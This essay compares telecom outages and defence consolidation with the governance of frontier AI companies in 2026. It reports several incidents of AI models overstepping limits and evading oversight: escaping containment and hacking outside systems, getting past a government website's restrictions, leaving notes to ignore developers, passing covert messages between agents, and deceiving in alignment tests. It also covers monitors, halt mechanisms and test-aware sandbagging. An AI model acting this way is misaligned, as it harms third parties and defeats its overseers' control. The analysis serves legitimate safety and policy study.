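On 6 December 2018, about 32 million people in Britain who used O2 or smaller brands on its network lost mobile data for most of a day. In Japan, SoftBank's roughly 30 million mobile customers lost service for more than four hours. SoftBank said operators in 11 countries had the same problem at the same time. They all used Ericsson software containing a digital certificate that had expired. Such certificates help computers confirm that software or other machines are genuine.

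Ericsson had made a basic mistake, since anyone who checked the certificate could have seen when it would expire. The company had been cutting thousands of jobs, although no public evidence links the cuts to the error. The larger problem was the error's reach, because an operator that forgot to renew its own certificate would have cut off only its own customers. O2 reportedly considered seeking up to £100 million from Ericsson, but even the full amount would be only about £3 for each person affected in Britain.

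Governments had little to do with Ericsson's position in 2018. Losses and falling prices had driven most of the mergers among equipment makers, although France supported Nokia's purchase of Alcatel-Lucent after Nokia made promises about French jobs. Britain's other three mobile networks kept working on the day of the outage because they did not depend on the faulty software.

In January 2020 the British government limited Huawei to 35 per cent of an operator's 5G access network, partly to avoid depending too much on one company. That July it banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and gave them until the end of 2027 to remove what they already had. The immediate reason was American sanctions on Huawei's chips, which made its future products harder to assess. The ban reduced one security risk but left British operators with only two large established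 suppliers of 5G equipment, Ericsson and Nokia.

### The day Rogers went down

Early on 8 July 2022, staff at Rogers, one of Canada's three national telephone companies, removed a filter while updating the company's network. Without the filter, a flood of routing information overwhelmed the central computers that carried both Rogers' mobile and home internet traffic. More than 12 million customers lost service, many of them for about 26 hours. Debit card payments failed across the country, and many people could not call emergency services.

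Canada's telecoms regulator hired a consultancy, Xona Partners, to review the outage. Xona found that Rogers had divided the update into seven stages and had first rated it high risk. As the early stages went well, an algorithm lowered the rating. By the sixth stage, the one that failed, the rating was "low", so the change got less scrutiny and testing. Vaughan had found the same kind of drift at NASA.

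Rogers' engineers also used the failed network to manage their equipment and, in many cases, to phone each other. They needed about 14 hours to find the cause. Rogers ran its mobile and home services through one core, so a single mistake disabled both. Xona did not consider this a design flaw, since many operators do it to save money, but Rogers agreed to separate the two.

The state's role was moderate. Canada limits foreign ownership of large telephone companies, which protects the three national firms, but its governments had also tried to help a fourth competitor. Rogers was still trying to buy another company, Shaw, when the outage happened, so the merger can't have caused it. The government let the merger go ahead in 2023, after Shaw's mobile business, Freedom, went to a rival. The same mistake might reach more people now that the companies have merged.

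### Emergency calls in Australia

An Australian outage in September 2025 shows that an error can be deadly without affecting millions of people. Optus, the country's second-largest operator, was upgrading a firewall, which filters traffic on its network. Ordinary calls still worked, but over about 13 hours, about 455 emergency calls failed in South Australia, Western Australia and the Northern Territory. The authorities linked the outage to at least two deaths.

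Kerry Schott, who reviewed the failure for Optus, found a series of mistakes by the company and its contractor, Nokia. Optus had suffered a nationwide outage less than two years earlier, so its managers had plenty of warning. Mistakes after such a warning are strong evidence of carelessness, but consolidation is a poor explanation for them, because Australia had licensed Optus in the early 1990s to compete with the state-owned monopoly, now called Telstra.

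A second network helps only if people's phones can use it when the first one fails. During the Optus outage, competitors' networks were working in much of the affected area, but many phones did not switch because they could still detect an Optus signal. Rogers' customers had the same problem in 2022, because its radio masts stayed on after the core of its network failed.

### What stops an error from spreading

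| Case | State's role in the concentration | Evidence of carelessness | Main reason the error spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T, 1990 | Moderate | Weak | Identical switches |
| DSC, 1991 | Weak | Strong: it skipped major testing | A supplier shared by separate companies |
| Ericsson, 2018 | Weak | Moderate: it missed a known date | A supplier shared across 11 countries |
| Rogers, 2022 | Moderate | Strong: it downgraded the risk | One core for mobile and home services |
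| Optus, 2025 | None: the state encouraged competition | Strong: it repeated earlier failings | Phones did not switch networks |

In these five well-known failures, the evidence of carelessness is no stronger where the state had done more to concentrate the industry. If anything, it is weakest at AT&T, which owed the most to government protection, though five cases are far too few to establish a pattern. How far an error spread depended more on how many machines or companies used the same software or equipment than on how many companies were in the market.

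Companies can limit the damage by installing new software on a few machines first. This works well when a fault appears immediately, as faults in bad patches often do. It probably would not have stopped AT&T's fault, which went unnoticed for weeks until two messages arrived at the wrong moment. It also would not have helped with Ericsson's certificate, which expired everywhere at once, no matter when each operator had installed the software.

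Using two different programs protects against both kinds of fault, but it costs more and gives engineers twice as much code to understand. Faults triggered by a rare combination of events are also harder to find if each program has half as many users to report them. An operator with a small engineering staff might be safer with one well-tested program, provided it has another way to restore service and carry emergency calls.

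After the Rogers outage, Canada's industry minister gave the large operators 60 days to agree on how to help each other in an emergency. That September, they signed an agreement to carry one another's emergency calls and, where possible, let customers roam onto a working network. The agreement gives customers some of the protection of separate networks, but only when the same fault has not affected those networks too.

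## How security policy is drawing AI companies towards the state

Canada left its telephone companies separate after the Rogers outage but made them help each other in an emergency. The US government has also left the frontier AI companies separate so far, but it has become much more involved in their business for reasons of national security. It promotes their exports, restricts who may use their models and chips, and has discussed owning part of them.

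### Favour for many companies

On 15 November 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that the Trump administration planned to name more than two dozen AI "national champions", including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The aim was to help them win foreign customers from Chinese rivals, according to *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI ‘national champions’* (Stan, 2026). The report relied on unnamed sources, and Reuters noted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump to name dozen AI firms as 'national champions'* that it could not immediately verify the report.

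The next day the Commerce Department named 33 consortia, groups of companies whose combined products it will promote abroad. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, reports that American diplomats will offer the products to foreign governments from a "menu". ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's new term for AI.) The consortia also get faster export reviews and priority for federal financing. They may turn out to be the champions under another name, but three days later Stan still wrote that the champions were yet to be named.

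With a list this long, the Commerce Department is favouring companies without consolidating the industry. The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) reported 78 applications, so the department accepted about 42 per cent of them in its first round. It was due to open a second phase on 30 November for companies that want help with a single deal. Companies that get this support keep their competitors, many of which get it too. In 1993, by contrast, the Pentagon encouraged its suppliers to combine.

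The programme could still help large companies more than small ones. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* required "full-stack" packages that included hardware, data, models, security and applications, so a small developer could take part only by finding partners for everything it did not make. Some of the 33 packages may also use the same models. Salesforce's package, for example, runs on other companies' models as well as its own. A flaw in one popular model could therefore affect several packages at once.

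Officials had a lot of discretion in choosing among proposals. Axios' *U.S. kicks off push to sell AI abroad* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department would not use a set scoring system, and that each applicant had to explain how its proposal served the national interest. That discretion gives companies a reason to stay on good terms with the administration. The strength of this incentive depends on how much the help is worth, and Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the programme might only approve deals that companies would have pursued anyway.

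### Control without ownership

The government has also decided who may use particular models. In June 2026 it released Anthropic's Mythos model, which it had previously blocked, to companies and government agencies. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" (Zimmermann, 2026, *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*).

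Lutnick's approval was a kind of second check, since he does not answer to Anthropic. But his department also promotes American AI abroad. The FAA similarly had to both promote and regulate aviation until 1996, when Congress removed its duty to promote it after the ValuJet crash.

*As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that by August the White House was working with AI companies on secret safety measures. Members of Congress criticised the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc", while technology companies suggested ways to keep federal contracts flowing. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed description of a safeguard can help people get around it. But outsiders can't judge measures they know nothing about, and a company negotiating its safeguards while seeking contracts may prefer cheap safeguards.

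The most serious conflict was between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

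The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer writes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority of the appeals panel accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A month earlier, a California court had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

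The government reasonably worried that a company could decide which missions the armed forces used its software for, even though they depended on it. But a limit on autonomous weapons is partly a judgement about how reliable the AI models are. Punishing a supplier for such a limit raises k, the cost of care in the model of a firm's choice of care, because the supplier can now lose a customer by insisting on a safeguard.

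The Pentagon could do this because other companies also sell advanced models, just as the Air Force could punish Boeing in 2003 because Lockheed Martin also launched rockets. A customer that can switch suppliers can punish a cautious supplier as well as a careless one. If only one company had been able to supply the Pentagon, that company might have got the assurances it wanted.

Less than two months after the ruling, Anthropic appeared on the reported list of national champions. The Commerce Department wanted to sell the company's models abroad while the Pentagon was treating them as a risk, so the government did not clearly favour or oppose the company.

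Security officials are also gaining influence over AI policy. On 4 October President Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads, according to the Washington Examiner. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule on access to advanced chips that the Commerce Department issued in November, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

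The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out new restrictions on exports to foreign data centres that supply a lot of computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power that they aren't allowed to buy. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. American-owned companies are exempt from this licence requirement if they meet reporting conditions, which gives them an advantage over foreign data centre companies in those five countries.

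### Proposals for state ownership

In June 2026 Trump confirmed that officials were considering government stakes in leading AI companies. "Pieces could be given to the American public", he said (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). White House officials had reportedly been discussing the idea with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for more than a year. OpenAI would donate shares to the government, and a fund would pass some of the profits to American households. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a much larger stake of 50 per cent in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

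The idea was less unusual than it would have been a few years earlier. The government had taken a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. In May 2026 it agreed to give $2 billion in grants to nine quantum computing companies in return for shares.

A stake would give the state a financial interest in the companies it is supposed to restrain. Suppose, using invented figures, that the government owns 10 per cent of a company worth $1 trillion, and that delaying a model for safety reasons would cut the company's value by 5 per cent. The delay would cost the public fund $5 billion. Avoiding a disaster might be worth that loss, but officials who had promised voters a dividend would take the loss into account.

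Much would depend on the rights that came with the shares. Airbus's experience suggests that governments do more damage by bargaining over management than by holding shares, so a fund without voting rights would probably interfere less with engineering, though it would also have less power to demand safety tests. Sanders's version could give the state that power, but the state would also bear half of any losses that resulted from using it.

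### No state-arranged merger so far

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI at least as capable as skilled people at nearly all mental work. It recommended long-term contracts and funding for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. Although the comparison suggests a single organisation, the original Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, also relied on many contractors, including DuPont and Union Carbide.

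The closest thing to such a project is the Genesis Mission, which Trump ordered in November 2025. It is a Department of Energy programme to speed up scientific research with AI, and OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others agreed to work with it as separate companies.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have not merged with one another. The biggest recent merger involving a frontier AI company was SpaceX's purchase of xAI in February 2026. Elon Musk already controlled both companies, and the deal did not remove a competing AI developer, but it made one of the Pentagon's main rocket suppliers a frontier AI developer as well. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a smaller developer, and licensed its technology. Britain's competition authority treated this as a merger and cleared it, but no government proposed either deal.

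Antitrust officials could consider security if two large developers proposed a merger. In March 2026 the heads of the two American antitrust agencies said that merger reviews could consider strategic and supply-chain risks (Fortes, 2026, *US antitrust need not sideline consumer welfare for industrial policy*). Weighing these risks could help or hurt a merger, as Boeing and Lockheed Martin found in the 1990s.

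*The Wrath of Khan*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, discusses Lina Khan's time at the Federal Trade Commission and argues for giving large companies more leeway. It accepts that breaking up established firms might eventually lead to more innovation, but argues that new companies take time to grow and that a country competing with a determined adversary may not have that time. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues instead that concentration makes the government dependent on a few contractors and turns research money into monopoly profits. Carril and Duggan's findings on the defence mergers support the point about dependence better than the one about profits.

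Truth on the Market's *How China Accidentally Made Consumer Welfare Cool Again* (2026) accepts that innovation and productivity have become sources of national strength but still argues that competition authorities should not promote national champions. In a November CSIS report, *National Security and Competition Policy*, Surnow (2026) proposes two tests to show what an antitrust case implies for security and whether it justifies looking beyond the effect on consumers. Tests like these would at least make officials explain a security exception, as the Pentagon did when it backed United Launch Alliance.

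Any such test would have to count only the firms that can really compete in a market. The OECD advises authorities to do this, since security rules, certification and a lack of government trust can keep out firms that have the technical ability. The Pentagon, for example, has fewer AI suppliers to choose from than a list of developers would suggest, because it is unlikely to rely on Chinese models and has labelled Anthropic a risk.

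### China's competing developers

China also favours and controls AI companies without merging them. In 2017 its science ministry chose Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek to lead national AI platforms, each in a different field. The state did not choose every successful company. DeepSeek, now one of China's best-known developers, grew out of a hedge fund in 2023 and was never one of them. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering many kinds of chatbot to the public. Stan reports that in October 2026 Chinese state media said Beijing had cleared DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, to take their models overseas.

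American officials often say the United States and China are in an AI race. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". This is hard to check from outside, because a government can't count an adversary's AI systems the way it counts missiles.

### How a race affects care

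The most precise argument for a single project comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), in which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman mathematically model several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between zero and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 1 a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0 it values that victory as much as its own.

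Suppose that everyone knows how capable each team is, and that the best team leads the second-best by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, so winning is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The leader is safe from being overtaken as long as:

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which means s ≤ Δ/e

The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, or full safety if Δ/e is more than 1. It takes more care when it has a longer lead or the teams dislike each other less.

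If each of n teams knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(ne − e + 1). If the teams don't know even that, they all choose s = μ/(ne). Both values are capped at 1. The table shows the chance of disaster when enmity is at its maximum and μ is 4, which means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 20% |
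| Only its own capability | 8% | 33% |
| Every team's capability | 23% | 45% |

In the model, the risk rises with the number of teams, as supporters of a single project would expect. More surprisingly, it also rises with how much teams know about each other's capability. A team that knows nothing about its position might give up safety for no benefit, because it could already be far ahead or too far behind to catch up. Once two teams know they are close, each can see that a small cut in safety might decide the race. The model only covers information about capability, so this result is not a reason for companies to keep safety methods to themselves.

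Adding teams to the race can reduce the risk when enmity is very low and teams know only their own capability. The best of five teams is usually more capable than the best of two, so it can take more precautions.

A merger could also change enmity (e). If five companies know each other's capabilities and have an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 27 per cent. Reducing them to two lowers the chance to 12 per cent if enmity stays the same. But if the two are rival national projects with an enmity of 1, the chance falls only to 23 per cent.

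With only one team, the model's risk is zero, because the team has no reason to hurry and full precautions always work. Neither assumption is realistic. The space shuttle's managers had no competitor but still hurried to meet a deadline. They also overestimated how safe the shuttle was, whereas in the model a team always knows its own safety level, s.

### One project or several

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, agree that centralising AGI development would reduce racing between Western companies, but are unsure how it would affect the race with China. A single project could slow down without losing to an American rival, but China might see it as a bid for dominance and speed up its own work.

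In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) present the reasoning behind a race between countries as a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets an outcome worth 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had held back.

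They dispute this picture because it leaves out most of the danger of racing. Suppose the risk of losing control of the AI lowers the payoff by 1.5 for any country that races. Racing alone is then worth 2.5, less than the 3 from holding back together. If the other country races, joining in is worth 0.5, slightly better than the 0 from holding back. Each country should therefore race only if it expects the other to. In this version, announcing a national project to win the race could cause the other country to start racing.

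The two sides of this argument disagree mainly about how large the danger is and whether either country can reassure the other. Rendall and colleagues add that uncertainty about AI could make war more likely, because each country might think it would win. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, by contrast, uncertainty makes teams more careful. Hiding progress might therefore slow a race between companies but make a confrontation between governments more dangerous.

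Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a racing country as one that avoids slowing its own developers and tries to slow its rivals'. The American chip rules are clearly an attempt to slow rivals' developers. But the block on Mythos does not fit with trying not to slow American developers, so US policy in 2026 was not simply a race.

Better security is the next argument for centralising. Suppose each of five projects has a 10 per cent chance a year of having its best model stolen, and the thefts are unrelated. The chance that at least one loses its model is:

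1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%

A single project with the same defences would have a 10 per cent chance of having its model stolen. It could probably also afford better defences, with help from the intelligence agencies. However, Hadshar and Davidson point out that a single project might provoke larger and earlier attacks, and that the government could help several companies protect themselves without merging them. A successful thief would also get a more advanced model, since the project would have built it with the companies' combined computing power.

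Supporters also hope that a project with a comfortable lead would give up some of it to work on safety. How much this would help depends partly on how safety research works. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the view that researchers learn most from studying the newest models, and may eventually need those models to do some of the research. If so, a pause would be much more useful late in development, when the models are strong, than early. A single project could choose when to pause more easily than five competitors, but only if its leaders resisted political pressure to keep going.

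Hadshar and Davidson object to a single project mainly because it would concentrate power. The people who controlled it might have the only advanced AI in the West, and companies and other countries would have less access to that technology. Today a company can refuse a use of its models that it considers wrong, and customers and staff who disagree with it can go elsewhere. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows how much refusing can hurt a company, even an independent one. Engineers inside a single state-backed project would find refusing harder still, because there would be no other employer at the same level.

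A single project would also leave researchers with no other project to compare it with, so they could not easily tell a fault in its methods from a problem that every advanced model has. If two companies train models in different ways and only one model hides its mistakes, researchers have a clue about the cause. Competitors can also encourage each other to adopt better practices by publishing tests and hiring people who care about safety. Hadshar and Davidson say it is uncertain whether this influence is stronger than the pressure to cut corners.

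They tentatively conclude that centralising would do more harm than good. The race model gives a real reason to want fewer competitors, but the benefit shrinks quickly if the remaining ones are hostile states. Keeping the companies separate is also easier to reverse, because a government can still combine them later, whereas splitting up a single project would mean persuading the people who ran it to give up control.

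## Which parts of the industrial record apply to AI

No government has yet consolidated AI development into a single project, so anyone predicting how careful such a project would be has to look at other industries. Most of those industries built machines that changed slowly, passed agreed tests and failed visibly. None of this is reliably true of AI models, so some lessons from the older industries apply more strongly to AI and others less.

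### Competition and OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to keep them offline. They broke into some of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

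OpenAI then slowed down. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. The company also put its largest planned training run on hold. It admitted that tighter security had brought "great cost and delays", and estimated that its new monitoring needs about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it covers. If a company monitored everything and had no spare chips, it would lose about 17 per cent of its capacity for other work:

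1 − 1/1.2 ≈ 0.17

Anthropic did not pause. It said its guardrails already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

On 20 September another OpenAI model, which was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, found a gap in the network filters and sent a question to an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

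That month OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had failed to meet the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

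These decisions show that a company with close rivals can still choose to wait. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of care than the two pauses, because it was based on the company's own tests, while the pauses followed break-outs. OpenAI's sacrifice was limited, since it announced a successor in November.

Cautious companies probably lose more ground to competitors in AI than they did in aerospace. A two-week pause takes up about 15 per cent of the cycle for a company that releases a model every three months, but it would have taken up less than 1 per cent of the five years Boeing spent developing the 777. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that Anthropic's safety policy let the company lower its required safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. A merger could remove that excuse, but only if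 no foreign project was close behind.

On the other hand, customers can change AI suppliers much faster than an airline can replace its aircraft, so competition also raises B, a company's own loss from an accident. A merger would remove that added loss along with the pressure to hurry.

Separate companies could agree to slow down together, but competition law may hinder this. TechSpot reports that Sam Altman has already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit by supporting a call from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to slow development. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman argue that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power", but they also call for limits on how far AI can exceed human abilities. Shared limits could relieve some of the pressure to hurry without a merger, if someone could check that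 every company obeyed them.

### Staff and money

A merged AI project would have to combine different safety practices. OpenAI and Anthropic could not agree in August on whether a pause was necessary, so someone would have to choose one company's rule or write a new one. American railways must write a plan before merging, and a similar plan for AI would reveal such differences. But AI methods change within months, so the plan would soon be out of date.

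The project could also lose people who knew why a safeguard existed, as Boeing did when it moved its damage model to Houston without the experts who understood it. AI companies have fewer veterans to lose because the technology is so new, but they also have less written experience to rely on.

Some safety staff are already leaving. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) reports that researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, personally estimated the risk of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, but judged current models low-risk.

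By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. Robinson called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, then urged staff who put safety first to leave the frontier companies.

Two resignations can't show what thousands of other employees think, and people who leave are likely to be among the unhappiest. But Robinson's job put him in a good position to see how OpenAI handled safety evidence. Hirschman's argument about exit suggests that if the most worried people keep leaving, the companies will lose the staff most likely to object. A single national project would probably keep more of them, though not all would speak up.

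The clearest difference between AI companies today and defence companies in the 1990s is money. Defence companies were shrinking, and layoffs and budget cuts explain much of the damage to safety culture at Boeing and NASA. AI companies are growing, so they can afford more testing and have less reason to dismiss reviewers.

Rapid growth can also be dangerous, as Boeing found when it tried to double production in 1997. OpenAI's Kai Chen told Axios that capabilities had grown faster than the company expected and that it had lacked adequate security controls (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). The AI industry's growth may also end. A slump would give governments the same reason to encourage mergers that the Pentagon had in 1993, and budget cuts could then coincide with consolidation.

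### Second checks without agreed tests

A Navy inspector can repeat someone else's measurement of a weld, and the weld is the same whether or not anyone is inspecting it. But there is no agreed way to measure whether an AI model is safe, and Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a model may recognise a test, underperform on purpose or conceal its goals.

Reviewers of AI therefore have to rely more on judgement, which pressure can change more easily than a measurement. Their independence matters more than it did for reviewers of rockets, even though their checks may catch fewer problems.

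AI has one practical advantage, which is that developers can rerun past work with a new model, while engineers cannot repeat a lost submarine's dive with a different valve. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI reruns records of past programming work to see how a new model behaves before letting staff use it outside the company's isolated research systems.

OpenAI has also borrowed the safety case from older industries. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes a full safety case as a distant goal, because greater capability brings new complexity and makes the rigour of aviation or nuclear power hard to match.

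Before the September escape, OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The first assumption was wrong but the second was right, so OpenAI learned of the mistake within minutes. Nobody corrected the Nimrod's safety case until after the aircraft had caught fire. AI companies can find a bad assumption much sooner if they record what their models do.

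OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out stricter rules. A model now has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. A central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, and the output also stops if that system fails. These are improvements, but the 35 seconds begin only when the order arrives, and most of September's delay came before anyone stopped the run.

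OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. This would make checking cheaper and faster. But if a company trains a monitor with the same methods as the model it checks, both might miss the same faults, much as NASA's and the contractor's engineers both believed that foam was harmless.

### Regulators who have to catch up

The FAA came to depend on Boeing over decades, but governments already depend on AI companies for expertise, without any merger. LawAI, a legal research institute, criticises how the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Fable, an Anthropic model. It says the government was apparently caught by surprise, relied on powers not designed for frontier AI, and did not give the company due process.

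The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal to make CAISI, the federal AI testing centre, evaluate frontier models before release. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release it if CAISI missed a deadline for the evaluation. An understaffed centre would be a very weak check. But there are only about five frontier developers, so a government team would not need to be enormous to cover them.

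Another option is to use private evaluators. Anthropic gave members of Congress a draft bill under which evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and AI companies could pay them, as long as their pay did not depend on the results. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

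This would be more independent than delegated certification, because the evaluators would not be the developer's employees. But an evaluator that wants to be hired again has a reason to please the developer, even if its fee is fixed. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft bill might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today. Anthropic defended its proposals as "sensible policies" but later said it would revise the bill, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

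Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government has to do the checking first, because a market of independent private assessors does not yet exist. Starting with private firms would risk repeating the FAA's problem of having too few engineers of its own to judge the people it had authorised.

Today the government can be strict about one company's model because customers can use another's while it is held back. If a merger left only one developer, the government would have to choose between tolerating a fault in that developer's model and going without frontier AI.

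### Faults that spread and faults that stay hidden

One AI model can serve millions of people at once, so a flaw in it can spread as widely as AT&T's faulty instruction did in 1990. AI agents can also pass information to one another in ways their developers did not intend. Fried and Sabin report that OpenAI's agents used an internal software store as a message board to exchange requests and answers between training tasks that should have been separate. Such exchanges could weaken any safeguard that relies on several copies of a model working independently. In one research project, OpenAI had 10,000 agents working together on a mathematical problem.

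A developer can correct a model on its own servers much faster than Airbus could repair 6,000 aircraft. But stopping a widely used model would cut off all its users, so a company or government might be reluctant to do it. Several separately trained models would give users an alternative and might not share the same flaw. A merged project that ran one model would lose both advantages.

AI failures can also be harder to see than a rocket explosion. Outsiders may never learn, for example, that an agent has uploaded a file without permission. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics website, and OpenAI did not notify the authorities until September. The company said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patients' records.

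OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by mid-October, according to Fortune (2026). In one, a model left itself notes to ignore its developers' messages. Under a procedure the company adopted in September, it aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases that involve other organisations can take longer.

Nineteen published cases don't show that OpenAI is more careless than its competitors. Chen said the industry had no common standard for disclosure, so a company that publishes more may just be more open. TechSpot reported that Anthropic has also admitted that its agents escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations.

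After the Hugging Face break-in, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own reports. A state-run project might classify such incidents, and its secrecy could protect its managers as well as its technology.

### Four questions for a central project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the US government should centralise AGI development, but proposes seven safety features in case it does:

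1. Channels for reporting dangerous capabilities and dissent.
2. Rules for pausing work.
3. A board with binding authority.
4. Internal audit and a separate team to monitor risk.
5. A division to track foreign projects and prepare for diplomatic crises.
6. Research on how to verify international agreements.
7. Limits on using AI to speed up AI research.

The SAFE AI Act, by contrast, would regulate companies without merging them. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026).

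| Question | OpenAI in late 2026 | Hastings-Woodhouse's central project | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the second check? | A group of its own leaders and a board committee, with outside tests of its most capable models | A board of technical experts, internal auditors and a risk team | Government evaluators inside each company |
| Who can stop a model? | Its safety, security and research teams can pause work after a serious alert; its leaders decide on release | Any technical worker at first, then the board; the president can also order a halt | The government, in an emergency |
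| How do people report problems? | Any employee can flag an incident and appeal to senior leaders | Staff can dissent anonymously through a representative | Companies must report incidents |
| Does a rival team review the work? | Not routinely | Not among the seven features | No, but competitors remain |

The most successful second checks, at the Aerospace Corporation and in the Navy's SUBSAFE programme, came from people who were not responsible for cost or schedule. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* falls short of this because it lets the company's leadership reject the advice of its internal safety group. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposed board would be stronger, because Congress would give it legal authority to block key decisions. A model could not pass a checkpoint, such as the start of training or its first use by staff, without a supermajority vote of the board.

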